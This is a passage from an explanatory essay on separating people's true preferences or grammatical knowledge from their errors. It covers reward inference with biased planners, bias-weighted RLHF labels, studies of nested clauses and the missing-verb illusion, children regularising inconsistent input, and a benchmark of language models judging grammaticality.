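- **Some rewards known.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 maps on which it had both the person's behaviour and their reward function. The researchers then used it to infer the reward function on 1,000 other maps.
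- **A planner assumed near-rational.** No rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted itself and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The simulated people moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type came in two versions, with and without Boltzmann noise. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner pursue it and measured the true reward the planner collected as a fraction of the maximum possible. The figures below average their results over the two versions.

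| Planner used to infer the rewards | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating a perfect planner | 87% | 47% |
| Network imitating a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned the biases, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learned the biases, starting near-rational | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming nearly perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

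On average across all the people, both networks that learned the biases did better than the networks with a fixed assumption. But a neural network only approximates planning. For a person who planned perfectly, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network trained with some known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

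That conclusion holds for the simulated people without noise, including the biased ones. For those with noise, the networks that learned the biases did far better than the exact calculation. An exact calculation that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done as well as the networks, so we can't tell from this comparison which approach would work better on real people, who are both noisy and biased.

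The test also did little to penalise models that ignored bias. Rohin Shah told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that the score depended mainly on identifying the square with the highest reward. A biased person who reaches that square by a poor route still reveals where it is.

Without the near-rational start, the network recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward, although it was the best at predicting behaviour. On new maps, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started near-rational. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet its inferred rewards were nearly perfect. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well a model had inferred what people wanted.

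Both methods rely on the researchers to decide what counts as a mistake. In the first, the researchers supply the reward function for some tasks. Filan suggested that experimenters could approximate this with real people by paying them in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one. This still assumes that people want to win. In the second, the researchers assume that people plan fairly well, and the program attributes behaviour to bias when it can't easily explain it by a change in the rewards.

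In the interview, Shah also gave the example of someone who eats cake but would, on reflection, want a long and healthy life. Filan objected that a person can care about both, and that such examples undervalue cake. By then, Shah had come to doubt that learning biases from behaviour would matter much for making advanced AI safe. He expected an AI system to learn what people want mostly in other ways, such as asking them and checking its plans with them.

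### Doubtful labels in human feedback

Much of the recent work concerns comparisons between two responses from a language model, where developers have many labels but know little about how each rater reached a decision. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each label. A second language model acts as a judge, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The label's β is then

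β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Training gives less weight to labels with a low β.

The researchers tested this on questions with known answers. In one classic problem, many people who read a description of a politically active woman named Linda judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. A model trained with a separate β for each label gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

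The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias on which it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points relative to training with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge tended to get backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They used known answers to choose k and θ and to evaluate the results. They did not train the judge on the correct answers, so its own scores largely determined how much weight each label received.

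There is no ground truth about what the woman prefers, and a judge's choice of β values could reverse the conclusion drawn from her evenings. With 7 purchases and 3 evenings without cake, the Boltzmann model implies that she prefers cake if every choice has the same β. If the judge gives her purchases a β less than 3/7 of the β it gives her abstentions, the model implies that she wants to stop. A judge that reflects the common view that cake is a temptation might well do this. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

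Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a bias that comes and goes with the rater's condition. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. Suppose strained raters supply 20% of the labels, and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting response by 15 percentage points. If 50% of labels would otherwise favour that response, 53% now do. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

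In the Bradley–Terry model, 53% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(53/47) ≈ 0.12, which is small, but training can amplify it. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small reward difference changes the model's behaviour. If the penalty strength is 0.1, the odds of the comforting response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

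These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data of their own. They predict that a rater's preference for comforting responses should grow with exposure to distressing material, but preference datasets rarely record raters' exposure or condition. Confirming this prediction would show only that a rater's state affects the label. Calling the shift a bias assumes that the unstrained judgment is the right one, but a strained rater might better understand what a distressed user needs.

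### Inattention or indifference

A near-even split between two responses might mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the first comparison as hard because it is close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are

η + βΔ,

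where Δ is the difference in value, β is how much attention the rater gives to that comparison, and η is any tendency unrelated to value, such as favouring the first response shown. A small β and a small Δ look the same in the data.

When attention varies between comparisons, standard training can produce the wrong ranking even if most raters are right about every pair. Suppose response A is best, B second and C worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are subtle. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious when it is compared with B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

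Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Giving each model a single score could not explain about 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Uneven attention could account for this, but so could differences in voters' questions or tastes. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

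Xing defines the true value of a response as the judgment that the principal, the party the raters work for, wants them to reach after considering everything relevant. A rater who considered everything relevant and still disagreed with the principal's criteria would therefore count as wrong.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in people who teach a robot by demonstration. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, always keeping the cup upright but passing at varying distances from a laptop. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The paper gives each feature of the task its own β. If the β for distance to the laptop is near zero, the demonstrations are uninformative about how much that distance matters.

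Their robot therefore tells the person which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. To choose the feature, it measures how much each one varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which people did or did not attend to that feature. A language model helps it concentrate on features people are likely to care about. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's reward functions better than asking about features at random or collecting more demonstrations.

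Here the person can say whether their earlier demonstrations left something out. The language model still influences which omissions come up, so the robot may never ask about something unusual that the person cares about. A question can also change the answer, since someone who had no view about the laptop may avoid it because the robot mentioned it.

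## How linguists separate knowledge of a language from errors in using it

All the methods described so far required someone to decide which parts of a person's behaviour were mistakes. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky gave the best-known account of how linguists can make the same decision about speech.

Chomsky began with an ideal speaker-listener, an imaginary person who knows their language perfectly and lives among people who all speak it the same way. This person is unaffected by what Chomsky called "grammatically irrelevant conditions", such as limits of memory, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors in applying one's knowledge, whether "random or characteristic". These conditions include both noise and bias, since a characteristic error is one that a person tends to repeat.

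An ideal speaker's performance would directly reflect their competence, but for everyone else competence is only one of several factors that produce performance. A recording of ordinary conversation contains false starts, broken rules and sentences that change direction halfway. Linguists and children learning the language both have to use such speech to work out the rules that the speakers know. In preference inference, competence corresponds to the reward function, while memory, attention and slips are part of the planner.

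In Chomsky's account, people apply most of these rules unconsciously, and a speaker's own description of them may be wrong. A grammar also doesn't describe the steps by which someone produces a sentence. Collins (2023), in *Generative linguistics*, argues that the phrase "ideal speaker-listener" obscures this point. A pendulum with a weightless rod, swinging in a vacuum, is still a pendulum, and Galileo's equation describes how it would move, but a speaker without memory, attention or a voice is not a speaker at all. On Collins's reading, a grammar describes one component of the mind, which contributes to speech but couldn't produce any by itself.

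### From speech and judgments to rules

Linguists start from what people say and from acceptability judgments, which are speakers' reports of whether a sentence sounds possible. They need the judgments because a recording can't show whether a missing sentence breaks a rule or whether nobody had a reason to say it.

Linguists then propose a grammar and limits on memory or processing, and check whether together these reproduce what people say, accept and reject. The limits need evidence beyond the sentences they are meant to explain, because otherwise a linguist could blame memory for any judgment that contradicted the grammar.

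English speakers say and accept sentences like "The key to the cabinets was rusty" all the time, which fits a grammar in which the verb agrees with its subject, "key". If someone says "The key to the cabinets were rusty", a linguist could propose instead that verbs agree with the nearest noun, "cabinets", but that rule would make the first sentence ungrammatical. If verbs agree with their subjects, the second sentence still needs an explanation. Perhaps the speaker lost track of the subject because another noun came in between.

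Linguists can recognise many slips of the tongue without comparing grammars, because speakers usually correct themselves, or would if they heard a recording. For example, a speaker may swap the first sounds of two words, as in "a lack of pies" for "a pack of lies", or say "left" when they mean "right".

Speakers' judgments about sentences need interpreting too, because a sentence can sound bad without breaking a rule. Chomsky calls a sentence acceptable if it is natural and people understand it immediately, and grammatical if the rules of the language generate it. One of his examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". This sentence is grammatical, but it sounds clumsy because so many words separate "called" from "up". Most people would say "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about".

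Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a mechanical test for whether a sentence is grammatical. Any such test would have to agree with speakers' judgments in clear cases before linguists could rely on it in unclear ones. Speakers' judgments therefore remain the final standard, and critics have since questioned whether they are reliable enough to serve as one.

### Nesting one clause inside another

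Centre-embedding, which means placing one clause in the middle of another, is the standard example of a rule that people seem to know but cannot fully use.

| Nested clauses | Sentence | Nouns waiting for a verb at the deepest point |
|---|---|---|
| One | The cake that the baker made fell. | 2 |
| Two | The cake that the baker that the mayor hired made fell. | 3 |
| Three | The cake that the baker that the mayor that the voters chose hired made fell. | 4 |

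Collins gives a simplified pair of rules that generates all three, apart from small words such as "that":

NP → N RC

RC → NP VP

A noun phrase can consist of a noun followed by a relative clause, and a relative clause can consist of another noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Because the second rule introduces a new noun phrase, the first rule can apply again, and the rules set no limit on how many times this can happen. For example, "the cake" takes the clause "that the baker made", "the baker" takes "that the mayor hired", and "the mayor" takes "that the voters chose".

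Readers understand the sentence with one nested clause immediately. Most struggle with two, and the sentence with three sounds like a random list of words. Yet they can work it out on paper by pairing each noun with its verb, starting from the innermost clause: the voters chose, the mayor hired, the baker made, the cake fell.

"The voters chose the mayor that hired the baker that made the cake that fell" also contains three relative clauses, but it is easy to follow because each noun gets its verb before the next noun arrives, so the reader has little to remember. The difficulty therefore does not come from length or the number of relative clauses. Chomsky knew of no clear case in which adding clauses at only one end made a sentence unacceptable. He cited a mathematical result that would explain this. A device with a finite memory can process any number of clauses added at one end, but enough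 nesting will exceed its memory, however large that memory is.

Chomsky suspected that memory size was only part of the explanation. A relative clause inside another relative clause seemed to him harder to understand than other kinds of nesting. If so, people may struggle to start analysing one relative clause while they are still analysing another.

George Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, compared knowing a language to knowing arithmetic, and argued that neither is just a collection of the responses a person gives. Someone who knows how to multiply will probably get 347 × 286 wrong in their head, but can reach 99,242 with pencil and paper. Written working only stores the intermediate results, without teaching any arithmetic, so the earlier failure must have been one of memory. The same reasoning applies to sentences with nested clauses, which a reader may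 fail to follow in their head but can work out by pairing nouns with verbs on paper.

Memory, which has limits anyway, explains the limit on nested clauses more simply than a rule of grammar would. Under a grammar that allowed at most two nested clauses, nobody would have to know a rule they can't use, but Collins argues that a linguist could state this grammar only by writing the same two rules and adding an instruction to stop. That instruction would almost never apply, because people hardly ever nest clauses that deeply in conversation.

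The bound would also be hard to write into the grammar. Limiting how often the relative-clause rule can apply would exclude the easy sentence about the voters along with the difficult one about the cake. Chomsky adds that a sentence can become unacceptable even when it uses several different rules only once each. Acceptability depends on how the parts of the whole sentence fit together, as one would expect if the problem were keeping track of them.

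This is mainly an argument from simplicity. In everyday conversation, a person whose grammar really did stop at two clauses would talk just like everyone else. Usage-based linguists hold that people learn only patterns of limited depth from the speech they hear. The best evidence against this view is that readers can work out what the deeper sentences mean. Collins points out that readers need no new information to do this, only help seeing where each clause begins and ends.

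Rhythm can provide that help. Collins describes work by Janet Fodor and colleagues on sentences such as "The rusty old ceiling pipes the plumber my dad trained fixed continue to leak". This has two nested clauses, like the second sentence about the cake, but it divides into three parts of similar length, with pauses after "pipes" and "fixed". It is much easier to understand than a similar sentence with a longer middle. Collins concludes that nested clauses are hard because they disrupt the rhythm of speech rather than because they overload memory. The comparison doesn't establish this, since a longer middle also makes readers wait longer for the remaining verbs. On either explanation, though, readers can understand the same structure under better conditions, which suggests that they knew the rule all along.

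### The missing verb

Some nested sentences sound better when part of them is missing. "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" seems fine at first, but "the maid" has no verb. A complete version would add one after "sent over", such as "was cleaning every week".

*Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues, 2010) reviews the early studies of this illusion. In a 1999 questionnaire by Gibson and Thomas, English speakers rated such sentences no worse without the middle verb than with it. Christiansen and MacDonald later made the two versions equally long and found that people rated the incomplete one higher.

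Gibson and Thomas explained this by adding up what a reader has to remember. After "the service", the reader is waiting for three verbs. Each expectation takes more memory the more people and things the sentence has introduced since the expectation arose, except that the main verb takes none. The maid's verb, together with the object that the reader must link to it, takes 4 units of memory, and the service's verb and object take 2. If 6 units are too many, the reader drops the expectation that takes the most memory, which is the maid's verb. The reader then expects only two verb phrases, so a sentence with two seems fine, and the last verb phrase of the complete sentence comes as a surprise.

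Vasishth and colleagues tested this by measuring reading times, in some experiments by having participants press a key to see each new word and in others by tracking their eyes with a camera. Their sentences resembled "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", and the incomplete versions left out the middle verb, "hurt". Readers who noticed the missing verb should have slowed down near the end of the incomplete version, but English readers slowed down on the complete one instead. In the first experiment, they also answered only 58% of yes-or-no questions about the complete sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

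German readers showed the opposite pattern. German puts the verb at the end of subordinate clauses, so its speakers have more practice waiting for one. German also requires commas around relative clauses, which might have helped readers keep count, but adding commas to the English sentences did not remove the illusion.

In *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) tested Dutch, which has German word order but doesn't require the commas. They also gave English sentences to native speakers of German and Dutch. The table shows how much longer readers spent near the end of the slower version, calculated from the estimates in the two papers.

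| Language of the sentences | Readers | Method | Slower version | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49 native speakers | Word by word | Complete | 33% |
| English | 47 native speakers | Eye tracking (re-reading) | Complete | 47% |
| English with commas | 50 native speakers | Word by word | Complete | 12% |
| German | 39 native speakers | Word by word | Incomplete | 14% |
| German | 51 native speakers | Eye tracking (re-reading) | Incomplete | 17% |
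| Dutch | 24 native speakers | Word by word | Incomplete | 13% |
| English | 39 German speakers | Word by word | Complete | 8% |
| English | 22 Dutch speakers | Word by word | Complete | 27% |

If German and Dutch speakers had developed better memories for unfinished clauses, they should have noticed the missing verb in English too. Reading a foreign language might have used up the extra capacity, but then the illusion should have been weaker in the group with better English. It was stronger in the Dutch group, who were students of English and averaged 28 out of 30 on an English test, than in the German group, who averaged 20.

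Frank and colleagues think that readers rely on the word patterns of the language they are reading. Three verbs in a row are rarer in English than in German or Dutch, so an English reader is less prepared for the third. Their results from a neural network trained on more than 10 million Dutch and English sentences supported this explanation. In Dutch, the word after the final verb was more unexpected for the network in the incomplete sentences (4.40 against 3.49), while in English it was more unexpected in the complete ones (2.46 against 2.15).

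The evidence has some gaps. The Dutch result was only just statistically significant, and the Dutch sentences differed slightly in structure from the English ones. Readers of English also showed no sign of losing the illusion as they saw more of the complete sentences during the experiment, although people can adapt quickly to other unusual constructions.

English grammar still requires three verbs for three nouns, but this complicates the explanation of the error. A memory limit that was the same in every language would produce the illusion in all of them, so a linguist also has to account for the reader's experience of each language. The explanation therefore depends more on language than the one for failures in mental arithmetic does.

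### Predicting what readers forget

Memory and experience may work together. Futrell (2023) describes a model in which a word is hard to read to the extent that the reader could not predict it from what they remember:

S(word | memory) = S(word | context) + memory cost.

Here S is surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the word is. The first term on the right is the word's surprisal for a reader who remembers everything so far, and the second is the extra difficulty due to forgetting. Futrell says such a model can explain, among other findings, why the missing-verb illusion differs between languages.

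Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, built a version that makes predictions for particular sentences. Their simulated reader forgets some words and uses its knowledge of English to guess what they were. If c′ is what remains in memory and c is a possible full version of the sentence so far, the difficulty of the next word w is

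−log P(w | c′) = −log Σ P(w | c) P(c | c′),

where the sum runs over every possible version c. The language model GPT-2 supplied the statistics of English. Hahn and colleagues set a limit on how many words the reader could retain on average, then used Wikipedia text to find which words were most worth keeping. The best strategy was to favour recent words and rare ones, so common words such as "that" tended to disappear.

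Forgetting a small word can change how many verbs a reader expects. In "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising", a reader who has forgotten "that" by the time they reach "patient" may reconstruct the opening as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient". This is already a complete sentence, so they don't expect "was". The mistake is less likely if the sentence begins with "The fact", because "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time and "report" only about 0.7% of the time. It is also less likely if "cured" replaces "annoyed", because a report can annoy a patient but can't cure one.

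Hahn and colleagues tested these predictions on 100 English speakers, and then on another 200 with new sentences. At each step, participants chose between the correct next word and one that didn't fit. The researchers measured how long participants took to choose the final verb.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Three nouns and verbs instead of two | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower |
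| "Fact" instead of "report", in nested sentences | 166 ms faster | 105 ms faster |
| "Annoyed" instead of "cured" | Not tested | 96 ms slower |

The advantage of "fact" reversed in sentences with no nested clause, where readers expected "that" and met a verb instead. A theory based only on memory load predicts no difference between the two nouns, while one based only on word patterns predicts the difference in these sentences but not in nested ones.

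The model also predicted when people would leave out a verb themselves. In a third experiment, 80 English speakers completed openings such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat". They more often produced too few verbs after nouns that rarely introduce a "that" clause, as did 60 Spanish speakers and 60 German speakers. The German openings had an extra outer clause, which earlier research had found to make German nesting nearly as hard as English. German readers may therefore have a similar limit but reach it at a greater depth.

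The predictions held only when the simulated reader retained an average of roughly 5 to 16 words. Still, Hahn and colleagues had not fitted its memory to nested sentences or reading times, so the results are more than a description of the data.

GPT-2 estimates which words are likely, but it does not provide a rule for identifying wrong completions. The model explains why people write two verbs in a sentence that needs three, but Hahn and colleagues could count this as an error only because they already knew what the grammar required.

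Later work develops the idea that people use their limited memory strategically. Xu and Futrell (2026), in *Strategic resource allocation in memory encoding*, propose a general principle for how readers divide it. Xu, Dillon and Futrell, in *Memory efficiency and resource-rational encoding in sentence processing*, add adjustable amounts of noise to a language model's internal states, because a model that retains its whole context too well is a poor match for a human reader.

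### Evidence that a response is an error

A linguist who calls a response an error needs evidence beyond its conflict with the grammar. The speaker may retract the response, or may stop giving it when they have more time or need to remember less. A limit that explains the error, such as limited memory, may also explain other failures. Similar evidence can help show whether a choice was an error, as when someone regrets a purchase.

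Retraction works best for slips of the tongue, which speakers often correct before anyone else reacts. It is less useful for the missing verb, because many readers notice the problem only when someone asks what the maid did. People also retract sentences that their own grammar allows. Someone who learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition may apologise for "Who did you talk to?" but keep saying it.

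More time can change judgments in either direction. Readers in a hurry often accept "The key to the cabinets were rusty", but are more likely to reject it if they have time to think. The sentence with three nested clauses seems like nonsense at first, but they can understand it with more time. In both cases, the considered judgment is closer to what the grammar predicts. "Cake the fell baker the made that" still seems bad however long readers look at it, which suggests that it breaks a rule. But time alone may not be enough. Gibson and Thomas's participants were filling in a questionnaire, not reacting to one word at a time, and still did not rate the incomplete sentences lower. To notice the problem, they may have needed to match each noun with its verb, which few people do unless asked.

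Independent evidence keeps researchers from using memory limits to explain away any awkward result. Limited memory explains why nesting clauses is hard and why adding them at one end is easy. Hahn and colleagues' simulated reader retains recent and rare words better than others, as people do in other memory experiments. It also predicted reading times for the unrelated sentences in their study better than the two rival theories did. By the same standard, the German and Dutch results count against Gibson and Thomas's original explanation, which would apply equally to every language.

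Sometimes a person fails to understand a sentence because they lack the grammatical knowledge it requires. *Real Language Users* raises this possibility for complex sentences and quotes Chomsky's suggestion that people with different levels of education may know somewhat different grammars. Suppose someone reading a complex sentence has pencil and paper, plenty of time and a clear view of where each clause begins, but still can't say who hired the baker. Limited memory is then a poor explanation, and the sentence may lie outside that person's grammar even if their neighbour understands it.

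## How children learn a grammar from speech that contains errors

A linguist can ask speakers whether a sentence sounds possible, and give them more time or a pencil and paper, but a young child has to learn the language from the speech they hear and whatever is happening around them. Some of that speech contains slips, and nobody points them out. To learn the rules, the child has to ignore these slips, which they could recognise only if they already knew the rules. Almost every child overcomes this difficulty, which someone inferring values from choices also faces.

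### A boy who signed more consistently than his parents

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they called Simon, who learned American Sign Language (ASL) entirely from his parents. His parents, also deaf, had started learning ASL only in their late teens. Like many late learners, they sometimes left out required parts of signs, and nothing in the context predicted when. Simon turned the forms they used most often into rules that he followed almost all the time. In most respects, his signing looked like that of children who had learned from native signers.

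Simon also turned one of his parents' errors into a rule. For vehicles, they most often used a handshape that is not typical in ASL, and he used it consistently. This is good evidence that he wasn't learning from another signer. It also shows that a child who makes the most common form the rule will preserve an error that he sees most of the time.

Simon may not have needed any inborn knowledge of grammar to do this. Mandelshtam and Komarova used the data on him to build a learning algorithm that can surpass an inconsistent source without any built-in assumptions about what patterns a language contains.

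### Children and adults learning an invented language

In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) tested whether adults would do the same. They taught 40 adults an invented language in which a short word, similar to "the", followed some nouns and not others at random. When the adults then described new scenes, they used the word, on average, about as often as they had heard it. The researchers also taught a smaller version to another 8 adults and to children with an average age of six.

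The table shows how many learners followed a consistent pattern, such as always or never using the word. Hudson Kam and Newport allowed each learner one exception.

| Learners | Nouns followed by the word in the sentences they heard | Learners with a consistent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, larger language | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Adults, larger language | 75% | 2 of 9 |
| Adults, larger language | 60% | 2 of 8 |
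| Adults, larger language | 45% | 0 of 10 |
| Adults, smaller language | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Adults, smaller language | 60% | 2 of 4 |
| Children, smaller language | 100% | 7 of 8 |
| Children, smaller language | 60% | 5 of 7 |

The groups were small, and the difference between children and adults is statistically significant only if the analysis includes the adults who learned the larger language.

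Four of the five consistent children in the 60% group never used the word. It followed most nouns in the sentences they heard, but they had also practised single nouns without it. Counting that practice, the word followed only 35% of nouns, so leaving it out was the more common form. Leaving it out may also have been easier, because two of the eight children who heard the word after every noun in a sentence dropped it too.

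The children's judgments did not match their speech. On a four-point scale, the 60% group rated sentences with the word 3.5 on average and sentences without it 2.5, although most of these children never said the word. A linguist might conclude that they had learned where the word belonged and left it out because of some limit on performance.

Adults can also become more consistent than their input if the input is complicated enough. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) used one main word after 60% of nouns and divided the other 40% among as many as sixteen alternatives. With only a few alternatives, adults reproduced the mixture, but with many they used the main word almost all the time. But when the alternatives appeared in predictable places, adults learned all of them. Children almost always made the language more consistent, even when the variation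 was simple.

This difference may not be specific to language. Hudson Kam and Newport describe older experiments in which people predicted which of two lights would flash next. If one light flashes at random on 70% of trials, someone who predicts it 70% of the time is right on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials, while someone who always predicts it is right on 70%. Adults usually matched their predictions to how often each light flashed, and young children were more likely than adults to always predict the more frequent light.

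### Estimating how much speech to ignore

Choosing the most common form doesn't tell a child whether the other forms are errors. Perkins, Feldman and Lidz (2022), in *The Power of Ignoring*, built a program to infer which forms are errors while learning which verbs take objects. In English, "fix" needs an object, "sleep" never takes one, and "eat" can appear with or without one.

Infants start learning these differences at about 15 months, but don't seem to understand until about 18 months that "what" is the object in "What did Amy fix?". To a younger infant, this sentence seems to have no object, so "fix" looks like a verb that doesn't need one, such as "eat". Questions beginning with words such as "what" and "who" make up about 15% of what English-learning children hear before the age of two. The parent's sentence is correct, but the infant misunderstands it and is misled in the same way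 as by a slip of the tongue.

Perkins and colleagues gave the program three assumptions in advance:

- A verb always takes an object, never takes one, or sometimes takes one, and these possibilities are equally likely.
- The program misreads some share of sentences, ε, which is the same for every verb.
- When it misreads a sentence, it sees an object with probability δ, which is also the same for every verb.

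The program has to estimate ε and δ as well as each verb's type. If θ is the share of a verb's sentences that should have an object, the program will see an object in a share

(1 − ε)θ + εδ

of them. For verbs that always take an object θ is 1, for those that never do it is 0, and for the rest it can be anything in between.

The researchers counted how often an object followed each of 50 common verbs in 803,188 words of speech to 27 children. They deliberately counted "What did Amy fix?" as having no object, as a young infant would. An object followed "fix" 91% of the time, "eat" 59% and "sleep" 3%. The program received these counts and nothing else about the sentences. It then worked as follows:

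1. It starts with random values for ε and δ.
2. For each verb, it calculates how probable each type is given the counts and the current values of ε and δ, and draws a type at random according to those probabilities.
3. It uses these types to draw new values for ε and δ, favouring values that fit the counts.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, until the results settle into a stable range.

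On average, the program estimated that it misread 19% of sentences and detected an object in 25% of those. Using the correct verb types, Perkins and colleagues estimated the true figures as 24% and 18%. By the program's estimates, a verb that always takes an object should appear with one about 86% of the time (1 − 0.19 × 0.75), and a verb that never takes one should appear with one about 5% of the time (0.19 × 0.25). "Fix" is close to the first figure and "sleep" to the second, while "eat" is far from both.

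The table compares the program with one that received the true error rates in advance and one that assumed it never misread a sentence. Each figure is the number of verbs a program put in the correct group.

| Program | Always takes an object | Never takes an object | Sometimes takes an object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates its error rates | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 35 | 33 of 50 |
| Knows its error rates | 7 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 35 | 30 of 50 |
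| Assumes no errors | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 50 |

The program that assumed no errors had the highest total, but only because most of these verbs sometimes take an object. Every verb appeared at least once with an object and at least once without, so the program classified all 50 as sometimes taking an object and found no rules.

### Why the program can estimate both at once

The program succeeds largely because it considers only three types of verb and assumes that errors are equally common for all of them. If each verb could have its own error rate, "eat" might be a verb that always takes an object, with the program missing that object 41% of the time. A shared error rate makes this unlikely, because "fix", "bring" and "throw" all appear with an object about nine times in ten, which helps the program estimate how often it misses an object for any verb, including "eat". The program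 could not make this estimate if every verb appeared with an object equally often.

The program goes wrong when errors depend on the verb. "Wear" always takes an object, but parents often ask "What are you wearing?", so an object follows it only 60% of the time. The program therefore classifies "wear" with verbs like "eat", whose object is optional. It makes the same mistake with "catch", partly because of phrases such as "get caught". For these verbs the error is a bias, and more speech of the same kind would not correct it.

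It is also doubtful that the woman who buys cake errs at the same rate in all her choices, since cake may tempt her in a way that her choice of bus home does not. But joint inference fails without some such restriction on the errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for preferences.

### Mistaking real variation for error

A learner that expects errors can also discard correct speech. "Throw" and "drop" both appear with an object 88% of the time. "Throw" always needs one, but "drop" can correctly appear without one, as in "The glass dropped." The program classifies both verbs as always taking an object and treats uses of "drop" without one as errors. A learner given only these percentages could not tell the two verbs apart.

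The program failed to recognise 13 of the 35 verbs that sometimes take an object, mostly because speech to children rarely varies in whether it gives these verbs an object. Perkins and colleagues tried building in the assumption that 90% of verbs are of this kind. The program then recognised 33 of the 35, but only 3 of the 9 verbs that always take an object, down from 6. Assuming lower percentages, up to about 75%, made little difference.

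Children do learn some variation correctly. English speakers switch between "walking" and "walkin'" depending on how fast and how formally they speak, and Hudson Kam and Newport cite studies in which children learned this kind of variation. The variation in the invented languages followed no such pattern.

Context could help with "drop" too. In "The glass dropped", the subject is the thing that falls, while in "What did she drop?" it is the person who lets go. A child who sees what happened could use this difference to tell a correct sentence without an object from one whose object they missed. Perkins and colleagues left this information out to see how much the program could learn from the counts alone.

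### Language models trained on raw text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text that contains errors, and the model can do this well without learning which words are errors.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested how well such models recognise errors in 30 languages. For each language, linguists supplied 50 correct sentences and 50 with a grammatical error, and the models had to say whether each sentence had a problem. The 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, were:

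- OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and GPT-OSS;
- Anthropic's Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5 and Sonnet 5;
- Google's Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 and Gemma 4;
- versions of Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Llama, Kimi and Nemotron;
- Seed 2.0 Lite, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored 0.36, and the median was −0.02. On average, models flagged 44% of the sentences with errors and 46% of the correct ones. They therefore had only a slight tendency to accept sentences, and most could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

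The sentences were unusually hard, because the linguists selected only those that at least two of five models had misjudged. Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that at most one of the selection models had misjudged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, compared with −0.16 on the main test. These sentences may have been easier than average, but the results show that the models can detect many grammatical errors. Burkert and colleagues also note that a model may have learned more about a language than its yes-or-no answers show.

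They hypothesize that models accept errors that are common in their training text. The linguists based many of the test sentences on mistakes that native speakers often make, so similar ones would have appeared many times in that text. One test would be to check whether models more readily accept errors that are more frequent there.

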